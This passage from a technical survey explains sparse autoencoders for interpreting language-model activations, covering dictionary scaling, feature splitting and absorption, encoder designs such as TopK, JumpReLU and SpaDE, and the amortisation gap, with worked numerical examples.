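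The reconstructions lost a lot of information, though. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. Cunningham and colleagues also found that accuracy declined smoothly as they increased the penalty, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition of the activations.

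A month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer. They started from the view that single neurons make poor units of analysis. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Towards monosemanticity*, says the SAE decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. A one-layer model is much smaller than a commercial one, so the main question was whether the method would scale.

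### GPT-4 and the cost of a reconstruction

Two groups applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to commercial models in 2024. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, which keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the sparsity level in advance and avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

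A large SAE can waste much of its dictionary on dead latents, which have stopped firing on any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting training with each encoder row pointing in the same direction as its atom, and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

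They also showed how much an SAE's apparent quality depends on the measure used. A common test replaces the activations with their reconstructions and compares the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By this measure, their SAE preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But setting the residual stream to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction looks good. Gao and colleagues therefore asked how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions, and found that it was about 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. This means GPT-4's predictions depend heavily on the part of the activations that the SAE fails to capture.

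Automated interpretation has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues give the example of a neuron-like unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" gets a high score because it covers every case where the unit fires, even though it also covers many cases where it doesn't. They warn that this kind of error gets worse in larger dictionaries, where latents are sparser and more specific.

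### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in March 2024. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The encoder, decoder and loss were those set out at the start of this section. They trained three SAEs:

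| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

They counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. The high share of dead latents was partly due to the training method, as Gao and colleagues' much lower figure shows. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents fired on each token on average, which in the largest dictionary is fewer than one in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

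To judge interpretability, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating examples for each of four latents with simple meanings. The scale ran from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the latent cleanly identifies the text it fires on). Strong activations nearly always matched the description, while weak ones often matched it only loosely. These four latents were chosen because they were easy to describe, so they don't represent the whole dictionary. For a fairer comparison, the researchers drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random and applied automated interpretation to both. The latents scored significantly higher. Most latents also weren't just copies of neurons. For 82% of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

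A later survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), reports that in several settings these scores were similar on average whether the SAEs were trained on models with learned weights or randomised ones. A high score therefore need not reflect anything the language model learned.

Testing a description on inputs that almost fit it gives stronger evidence. One latent fired on a Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence, so it is not a general typo detector. It fired on division by zero too, so "misspelled variable" was too narrow a description. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

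These tests mostly measure whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure the reverse, whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present. They did find clear gaps in coverage. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents. Several latents together can still identify a concept that has no latent of its own. For instance, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York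 City.

### One latent from text to steering

The best-known latent, number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Essentially all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. It has the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

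To test the latent's influence on behaviour, Templeton and colleagues clamped it, which means that they held it at a chosen value while the model ran. Lamsiyah and colleagues set out how to do this without introducing other changes. To move latent i from its natural value zᵢ to a new value v, one replaces the activation x with

x + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ.

This preserves the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing x with an edited reconstruction would also remove that part, so the result would combine the effect of the edit with the effect of the removal.

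When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the latent's description by looking only at texts where it fires, then tested that description in a conversation where the latent was otherwise inactive. So the description also correctly predicted the effect of adding the atom. They call results of this kind compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the latents.

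This conclusion seems too strong for steering alone. Setting a feature to ten times its natural maximum shows how the model responds to an activation it would never normally produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which an edit changes a model's answer through a previously dormant pathway. The edited direction has two components. One tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. An edit can therefore have the expected effect without revealing how the unedited model works.

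Switching off latents that are already active comes closer to testing the model's normal computation. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. When they asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as expected if they encode steps specific to the first question.

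How strongly a latent activated was a poor guide to its importance. The California latent was only the 97th most active across the prompt, and three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues describe this example as somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts. They also say they lack rigorous ways to check whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

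They also tried simpler directions, found by subtracting activations on a few negative examples from activations on positive ones. Most of these failed to steer the model as intended, even where latents succeeded. Later comparisons have also qualified this advantage. In a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for simple differences of average activations and 42.3 for an SAE version, though the two used different layers.

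### Splitting and absorption

A single latent in a small dictionary tends to become several in a larger one, which is called splitting. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, which are more specific. Their atoms point in similar directions to the atom in the smallest dictionary. Splitting makes it difficult to say how many concepts a model has, since the answer depends on the size of the dictionary.

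Absorption happens within a single dictionary. Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem in 2024, found cases where a latent for words starting with S fires on most of them but not on "short", which has its own latent. The latent for "short" has absorbed the general latent's contribution. Anyone who used the general latent to detect words starting with S would miss "short", even if the model represents its first letter well.

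A small calculation shows why training favours this. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where a is the direction for "starts with S" and b is the direction for whatever is particular to "short". Suppose the activation is a + b on "short" and a on any other word starting with S.

- With a and b as atoms, "short" has the code (1, 1), and its sum of weights is 2.
- With a and (a + b)/√2 as atoms, "short" needs only the second atom, with a weight of √2 ≈ 1.41.

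Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, and they give the same codes to all the other words. The second has a lower penalty, so training favors it, even though the first corresponds to the concepts we started with. A limit on the number of active latents also favors the second dictionary, because it represents "short" with one atom instead of two.

The saving depends on b never appearing without a. To represent b alone, the second dictionary would need a weight of −1 on a, and the code can't contain negative weights.

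### Why optimal dictionaries have this structure

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, turns this observation into a general condition that a dictionary must meet if no small change to it and its codes can lower the loss. The theory covers the loss given above, with atoms of length 1 and non-negative weights, but without an encoder. Every input gets its best possible code, so there is no amortisation gap. The theory makes no assumption about how the activations arose.

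The dictionary with atoms a and b fails this test. If we rotate b towards a by a small ε, the code for "short" has a weight of about 1 on the rotated atom and 1 − ε on a. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the sum of weights drops from 2 to about 2 − ε. Since a tiny rotation lowers the sum, this dictionary isn't a local optimum, so it can't be the best one either.

Let p and q be two latents, where q is zero on at least some inputs. Let m be the average value of q over all inputs, and let θ be the angle between the two atoms. Under Dorrell's condition, 1 − cos θ in an optimal dictionary must lie between the smallest and largest values of q/m on the inputs where p is zero.

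Suppose p is a latent for dogs and q is one for labradors. Since every labrador is a dog, q is zero whenever p is zero. The smallest and largest values of q when p is zero are therefore both 0, so cos θ must be 1 and the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate latents for a general concept and a special case of it if the latent for the special case fires only when the general one does.

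Absorption avoids the problem because the dog latent does not fire on labradors. If the labrador latent fires with equal strength on 1% of inputs, q/m is 100 on those inputs and 0 elsewhere. The permitted range is then 0 to 100, which includes every possible value of 1 − cos θ (0 to 2), so any angle is allowed. Splitting gets the same result by giving each breed its own latent and dropping the general dog latent. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the finer latents stands for "none of the other categories".

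Splitting therefore tells us little about how the language model organises its concepts. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. The model may well represent base64 as a general concept too, but this loss would split the general latent either way.

The theory also implies that splitting has no natural end at which the dictionary reaches the true concepts. Suppose an input's code has weights of 3 and 4 on two perpendicular atoms, for a sum of 7. A single atom pointing straight at the input would need a weight of only 5. If the dictionary is wide enough, an optimal solution can therefore give each input its own atom, shared only with inputs that lie in the same direction from the offset c. Gao and colleagues similarly note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active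 latent could reconstruct everything perfectly while having no structure at all. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features, but Dorrell's result gives a reason to doubt that a larger dictionary of this kind would ever reveal a definite total.

The condition allows latents to overlap heavily, as long as the specific one sometimes fires strongly without the general ones. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary include three that overlap in this way: one for this bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for names of landmarks. Even one input where the first fires strongly without the other two can be enough, because the condition depends on the extremes of the range and not on how often they occur.

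The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy it without being optimal. It applies to ideal solutions of one particular loss, whereas real SAEs have encoders and may not use a penalty at all. Dorrell therefore checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI, and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of English web text used for training. Dorrell did find violations when applying the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia and to computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired widely, including every time a grammatical latent for words like "as" fired. The loan-word latent had become a general category that contained the grammatical one, which the theory rules out for a dictionary trained on French.

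## The encoder as a projection: ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and SpaDE

Dorrell's theory gives every input its best possible code. A real SAE can use only the codes its encoder computes, and the encoder's form limits which codes are possible. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the encoder's form therefore also limits which concepts an SAE can find. If this is right, two types of SAE could find different concepts in the same model, even if they reconstruct its activations equally well.

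They split the encoder into two stages. The first computes a list of scores, v = Wx + b, one per latent. The second replaces v with the code z that minimises ‖z − v‖² within some constraint set S. This second stage is a code-space projection, which finds the allowed code closest to the scores, whereas the sparse projection from the first section finds the allowed reconstruction closest to the activation. The two projections can give different results.

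### The constraint sets

Suppose an SAE has four latents and the scores are v = (1.4, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5). The code then depends on the type of encoder:

| Encoder | Allowed codes | Code for v |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no negative entries | (1.4, 0.9, 0.3, 0) |
| TopK with k = 2 | no negative entries, at most two non-zero | (1.4, 0.9, 0, 0) |
| Sparsemax | no negative entries, sum of 1 | (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) |
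| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | not a single projection | (1.4, 0.9, 0, 0) |

For ReLU, the constraint applies to each entry separately, so the projection replaces each score with the nearest non-negative number. For TopK, setting a score to zero adds its square to the squared distance, so keeping the largest positive scores minimizes the distance.

The third set, the vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1, is the probability simplex. Projecting onto it means subtracting the same number τ from every score and setting negative results to zero, with τ chosen so that the entries sum to 1. Here τ is 0.65. If the scores were closer together, say (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.5), τ would be about 0.07 and the code would be (0.43, 0.33, 0.23, 0), with three active latents instead of two. So the number of active latents can vary between inputs. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*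 (2026) uses this projection, called sparsemax, for this reason.

JumpReLU keeps every score that reaches a threshold θ and sets the others to zero. Hindupur and colleagues write it as

JumpReLU(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θ·H(v − θ),

where H replaces each non-negative entry with 1 and each negative entry with 0. The first term is the ReLU projection of the shifted scores. H is also a projection after a shift, since adding ½ to each entry and moving to the nearest list of zeros and ones gives the same result. JumpReLU is therefore a combination of two projections.

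JumpReLU can't be a single projection onto any set. Such a set would have to consist of JumpReLU's possible outputs, which for θ = 0.5 are the vectors whose entries are all either 0 or at least 0.5. Projecting onto that set would move a score of 0.3 to 0.5, the nearest allowed value, but JumpReLU returns 0.

### When the two projections agree

Suppose the atoms are orthonormal, which means that they have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, and the scores are their inner products with the activation, v = Dᵀx. For any code z,

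‖x − Dz‖² = ‖v − z‖² + ‖x − Dv‖².

The last term doesn't depend on z, so for any constraint set, the code closest to the scores also gives the best reconstruction. In this case, TopK computes the exact sparse projection of the activation (with non-negative weights), and ReLU computes its projection onto the cone of all non-negative sums of atoms.

The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary can't all be perpendicular. If they have length 1 but overlap, the formula becomes

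‖x − Dz‖² = ‖v − z‖² + Σ zᵢzⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) + constant,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different atoms. The code-space projection minimises the first term and ignores the sum. When k = 1, every product zᵢzⱼ is zero, so TopK still finds the best single atom. With k active atoms and overlaps of at most μ, the sum is at most (k − 1)μ‖z‖². The two projections therefore nearly agree when (k − 1)μ is small, which is also the condition for low interference between atoms.

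The atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) show what can go wrong when it isn't small. The activation (1, 1.1) equals d₁ + 1.1·d₂, and its inner products with the three atoms are 1, 1.1 and 1.48. TopK with k = 2 keeps d₂ and d₃ and reconstructs (0.89, 2.28), which misses the activation by 1.19. The support is wrong as well as the weights, because no non-negative weights on d₂ and d₃ reconstruct the activation exactly, while d₁ with either of the other atoms can.

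*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes SAEs as implicitly learning a projection operator onto the cone of their atoms. For overlapping atoms, this is only loosely true. The point (2.2, 1.6) is already in the cone of our three atoms, so a true projection would not change it. But if we apply ReLU to its inner products with the atoms and use the results as weights to sum the atoms, we get (3.76, 3.68). Training W and b separately from D reduces such errors, but, as the previous section showed, one set of rows can't be right for every combination of these atoms.

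### Thresholding as one step of an optimiser

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the same encoders from an algorithm for sparse coding. Suppose the dictionary is fixed and we want the code that minimises

½‖x − Dz − c‖² + λR(z),

where R is some penalty on the code. The proximal gradient method starts from an initial code and repeats two operations. It first changes the code in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest, which gives a vector u. It then replaces u with the code z that minimises ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z). This second operation is called the proximal operator of the penalty. If R is zero on a set S and infinite everywhere else, the proximal operator is the projection onto S, so projections are a special case.

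If z starts at 0 and the step size is 1, the first step applies the proximal operator to Dᵀ(x − c). Replacing Dᵀ with a trained matrix W, and −Dᵀc with a trained vector b, gives the encoder of an SAE. The encoder therefore takes one step of a method that normally takes many, and relies on trained weights to compensate for the missing steps. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such encoders are not expressive enough and repeats the step five times.

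The penalty determines what kind of threshold the encoder applies. If R is the sum of the weights and negative weights are forbidden, the proximal operator is max(uᵢ − λ, 0), which is called soft thresholding. With λ = 0.5, our scores become (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0). Subtracting λ makes the surviving weights too small, which is the shrinkage effect from the previous section. Plain ReLU is the limit as λ goes to 0.

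If R counts the non-zero weights instead, keeping a score adds λ to the objective that the operator minimizes, and setting it to zero adds half its square. With λ = 0.125, the operator sets 0.3 to zero, which adds only 0.045, and keeps 0.9 at its full value, because setting it to zero would add 0.405. This is hard thresholding, with a threshold of √(2λ), or 0.5 here. JumpReLU is therefore a single proximal operator, even though it isn't a single projection.

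All of these encoders forbid negative weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits concepts with two opposite ends. If one direction in the model runs from "male" to "female", a single atom with a signed weight could represent both, but an SAE with non-negative weights needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. With k = 3, it turns our scores into (1.4, 0.9, 0, −0.5), while TopK gives (1.4, 0.9, 0.3, 0).

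They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models, the largest being Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. This alone is weak evidence for two-ended concepts, because AbsTopK allows every code that TopK allows and many more. Better evidence is a latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. But an SAE could also use the two signs of one latent for unrelated concepts that happen to point in roughly opposite directions, and we can't tell from one matching pair how often that happens.

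Zhu and colleagues also steered two of the models towards safer answers and measured what this did to their general ability. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B at layer 18, where higher is better on both benchmarks:

| Method | MMLU (general knowledge) | HarmBench (safety) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.3 | 17.0 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| TopK SAE | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| AbsTopK SAE | 75.9 | 81.3 |
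| Difference of average activations | 75.8 | 80.6 |

They ran this comparison at two layers of each model, and AbsTopK beat the other two SAEs on both benchmarks every time. The last method needs labelled examples and finds only one direction, but it was within one point of AbsTopK throughout and had the higher safety score in three of the four cases. So allowing negative weights seems to close most of the gap to this simple method but gives no clear advantage over it.

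### Where a latent can fire

A latent's receptive field is the set of activations on which the latent fires. A latent can be monosemantic only if its receptive field covers one concept and excludes the others, so the shapes the field can take limit which concepts the latent can isolate.

A ReLU latent fires wherever its score is positive. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. With either encoder, a single latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

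A TopK latent fires when its score is among the k largest, so its receptive field depends on the other latents too. If the scores are inner products without offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. Which latents fire then depends on the activation's direction, not its length, and each receptive field is a union of infinite pyramids with their tips at the origin. TopK also uses up to k latents for every input, however simple or complex.

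Hindupur and colleagues designed a new SAE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder (SpaDE), to avoid both limits. It has a point wᵢ for each latent, called a prototype, and computes the scores

vᵢ = −λ‖x − wᵢ‖²,

so prototypes near the activation score highest. It then projects the scores onto the simplex. Because adding the same number to every score doesn't change that projection, only the differences between distances matter.

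For example, with prototypes at (1, 0) and (3, 0) and λ = 1, the activation (1.1, 0) has the code (1, 0) and the activation (3.2, 0) has the code (0, 1), although the two activations point in the same direction. Both latents fire only if the activation's first coordinate is between 1.75 and 2.25, and a larger λ would narrow this range. With more prototypes, a latent's receptive field can be a bounded region around its prototype. During training, a penalty of Σ zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖² pulls each prototype towards the activations on which its latent fires.

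SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) introduces a variant that scores by cosine similarity and so can no longer distinguish activations by length.

### Tests on clusters, a small grammar and images

To test these predictions, Hindupur and colleagues first placed six tight clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. Each cluster represented one concept. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest. But each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the outer three, so any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one outer cluster.

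They scored each latent by its F1. ReLU and JumpReLU reached a perfect score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one, the score of a latent that fires on the cluster and both of its neighbours. The geometry allows 0.67, because a half-plane can contain the inner cluster and only one other. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster.

TopK did fairly poorly on both kinds, but receptive fields can't explain this, because the six clusters lie in six different directions and TopK latents could in principle isolate all of them. Hindupur and colleagues set k to at least 4, although the data had only two dimensions, and found that TopK often learned two perpendicular latents that served as coordinates for the plane. This gave it a lower reconstruction error than the other SAEs, but the latents didn't isolate the clusters. Receptive fields show which concepts an SAE could isolate,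 but an SAE trained for good reconstruction may not learn to isolate them.

The second experiment used concepts of different complexity, represented by five clusters in a 128-dimensional space that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. For the simplest cluster, the smallest such k was 8, because the experiment included only powers of two. The other three SAEs used more latents for the more complex clusters, and with one setting, the number of latents SpaDE activated almost matched each cluster's dimension.

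This shows that a fixed k suits some inputs better than others. But the points in each cluster spread equally in all of its dimensions, so there is no sparse structure inside a cluster. An SAE that uses 126 latents for a 126-dimensional cluster has only found a set of coordinates for it.

The third experiment comes closest to language. Hindupur and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sentences from a simple artificial grammar modelled on English, and then trained SAEs with 256 latents on their 128-dimensional activations. The concepts were the parts of speech. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1, while the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower and needed different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. The comparison favoured the older encoders, because Hindupur and colleagues reported the older encoders' best results over many settings but kept SpaDE's penalty at a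 value chosen in the experiment on clusters. SpaDE also had the most monosemantic latents on the activations of DINOv2, an image model, for photographs from ten classes.

None of this is direct evidence about large language models. The clusters had the two properties SpaDE was designed to handle, so they suited it just as the synthetic data of Sharkey and colleagues suited ordinary SAEs. More importantly, the concepts in all four experiments are mutually exclusive. A word in the grammar has only one part of speech, for example, but an activation in a large model may represent French, legal language and a plural noun at once.

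SpaDE could reconstruct such combinations poorly. Suppose it has one latent for French, with both its prototype and its atom at (1, 0), and one for legal language, with both at (0, 1). The activation for a French legal text is (1, 1), which is equally far from both prototypes. Since the weights must sum to 1, the code is (0.5, 0.5) and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5), half as long as the activation. Hindupur and colleagues prove that simplex codes can represent any ordinary sparse code if one rescales the data and adds an atom at the origin, which absorbs whatever weight is left over. But the proof doesn't show that an encoder based on distances would find these codes.

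### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts don't fit a single direction because their values vary continuously or form a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study such concepts in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They filled sentence templates with different days, ages, temperatures or colours and plotted the resulting activations along their principal components. The days of the week formed a loop. The researchers call such shapes manifolds, meaning low-dimensional curves or surfaces, and model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds. The usual picture of concepts as directions is the special case where each manifold is a straight ray.

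The model seems to use these shapes. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the corresponding outputs changed smoothly.

An SAE can represent a circle in several ways:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of atoms spans the plane of the circle, and their weights change smoothly as the activation moves around it. Two atoms are enough if weights can be negative. With non-negative weights, a circle around the origin needs at least three, because two atoms cover only the wedge between them.
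- **Shattering:** different atoms cover different parts of the circle, such as one atom for each day.
- **Dilution:** many atoms with overlapping ranges fire together, and no small group of them accounts for the whole circle.

Sparsity can favour shattering because an atom pointing at Tuesday can represent it with one active latent, whereas capture may need two. Bhalla and colleagues prove that low reconstruction error guarantees capture if some k atoms span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace and the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). This bound is another form of Donoho and Elad's uniqueness condition and is just as strict here. The proof also assumes an ideal method for finding codes, so it doesn't apply to the encoder of a trained SAE.

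On synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, TopK SAEs came closest to capture at k of about 4, with shattering at lower k and dilution at higher k. Bhalla and colleagues also trained five types of SAE on Llama, with sparsity levels of 64 to 256, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They counted how many atoms it took to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as atoms were added well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

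Most SAEs represented years with some latents for the last digit, which fired on one year in every ten, and others for the decade. For days of the week, the receptive fields had the shapes that Hindupur and colleagues predicted, with flat boundaries for the SAE trained with a sum-of-weights penalty and angular sectors for TopK. This is the best evidence that their analysis applies to a large language model, although it comes only from plots for a single concept.

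If many concepts are spread out in this way, a single latent may describe only a small part of a concept, and steering with it may push the activation off the manifold. Researchers would then have to interpret latents in groups. Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups by modeling statistically which latents fire together or exclude one another, after adjusting for how often each fires. On three known manifolds, this separated the groups more clearly than comparing atom directions did. They still call such methods a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

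It's less clear how common manifolds are. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts with an obvious continuous structure and wrote sentences that varied mainly in that one respect. Their results show that some concepts have curved representations, but not what share of a model's concepts do. The latents for years are also fairly easy to understand, since digits and decades are themselves meaningful concepts.

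### Concepts that persist across tokens

SAEs also treat each token separately, although neighbouring tokens in a text have much in common. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this implicitly assumes the codes at different tokens are independent. The loss for a passage is the sum of the losses at its tokens, and minimising it can be read as finding the most probable codes given the activations. The squared errors then correspond to random noise, and the penalty corresponds to a prior over the codes, with probability proportional to the product of exp(−λR(zₜ)) over all tokens, where zₜ is the code at token t. Each factor depends on only one token's code, so the codes are independent under this prior.

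Activations at different tokens are far from independent. In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that up to about 80% of an activation's variance lay along directions already present in the activations of the preceding 100 tokens or fewer. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew steadily through a passage, so a value of k that suits the first sentence may be too small later. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if k is no larger than the local dimension of the activations and the reconstruction is accurate, arbitrarily close activations can have different codes.

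Neighbouring tokens can still get similar codes under the assumption of independence. A sensible encoder will usually give similar codes to similar activations, but nothing in the loss encourages it to do so for neighbours. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, make the same point about images, where shuffling an image's patches leaves an SAE's loss unchanged. When they added a term that encouraged neighbouring patches to share part of their codes, the SAEs recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but reconstructed the activations of a real image model less accurately.

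For language, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer computes a predictable part from earlier activations, and an ordinary SAE encoder finds a sparse code for the rest, which they call the novel part. Trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, it explained 79% of the variance in the model's activations on web text, about as much as the best standard SAE.

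In 50 stories with clear event boundaries, the codes for the predictable part were much more similar within an event than across events. Standard SAE codes showed little similarity either way and tended to group tokens by word. Some of the similarity within events is built into the method, because the predictable part is a weighted average over earlier tokens. Two nearby tokens have almost the same past, so their codes would be similar even if the model did not represent events.

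The same design makes part of the code harder to interpret, because the loss penalises only the code of the novel part, and the code of the predictable part can be too long to read as a list of concepts. On web text, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, compared with 66% for the novel part. Most of what changes from one token to the next therefore still has a sparse code.

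## Solving for each code instead of predicting it

An SAE's encoder computes every code with one matrix multiplication and one threshold. The older method fixes the dictionary and searches for the best code for each activation separately. This takes much more computation, so it is worthwhile only if the codes improve a lot, or if better codes during training lead to better dictionaries.

### Why one pass isn't enough

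The amortisation gap is the loss from predicting codes instead of solving for them. It arose in the three-atom example because no single encoder could return the right codes both for all non-negative sums of d₁ and d₃ and for all non-negative sums of d₂ and d₃. But that example is an unfair test, because with three atoms in a plane, many points have several exact codes. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the gap remains even when each activation has only one sufficiently sparse code, which a search could in principle find.

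The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the encoder z = ReLU(Wx) returned the correct code for every sum of one or two atoms.

1. Apply it to a single atom dⱼ. The correct code is 1 on latent j and 0 elsewhere, so latent j must have a score of 1, and all other scores must be zero or negative.
2. Apply it to dᵢ + dⱼ. Because W is linear, latent i's score is the sum of its scores on the two atoms. Its score on dᵢ is 1, and the total must also be 1, so its score on dⱼ must be exactly 0.
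3. The same holds for every pair, so WD must be the identity matrix with m rows and columns, which has rank m. But activations have only d dimensions, so the rank of WD is at most d. In an overcomplete dictionary d is smaller than m, which is a contradiction.

Each row of W would have to be perpendicular to every atom except its own, but the space has too few dimensions for that. Adding offsets to the scores doesn't help.

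The theorem is about recovering every possible code exactly, and it does not estimate how large the errors are on typical activations. O'Neill and colleagues point to earlier results in which a one-pass encoder finds the right atoms with high probability when the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. The second step also requires pairs of atoms that occur together, because a negative score is enough for atoms that never do.

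*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many dimensions are needed to recover the codes when a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear search needs about 920, while a purely linear method needs about 20,000, even if small errors are allowed. A model with 4,096-dimensional activations would be between the two. An SAE's encoder starts from linear scores, but it isn't purely linear, since its threshold can remove small errors.

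### Gradient step, threshold, repeat

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) searches for the non-negative code that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

It repeats the proximal step from the previous section, which an SAE's encoder takes only once. Starting from z = 0, it works as follows:

1. Compute the residual r = x − Dz, which is the part of the activation that the current code fails to explain.
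2. Compute u = z + ηDᵀr. This raises the weights of atoms that point along the residual and lowers those of atoms that point against it.
3. Subtract ηλ from every entry of u and set negative results to zero. This is the new code.
4. Return to the first step until the code stops changing.

The step size η is usually 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DDᵀ. For our three atoms that eigenvalue is 2, so η = 0.5.

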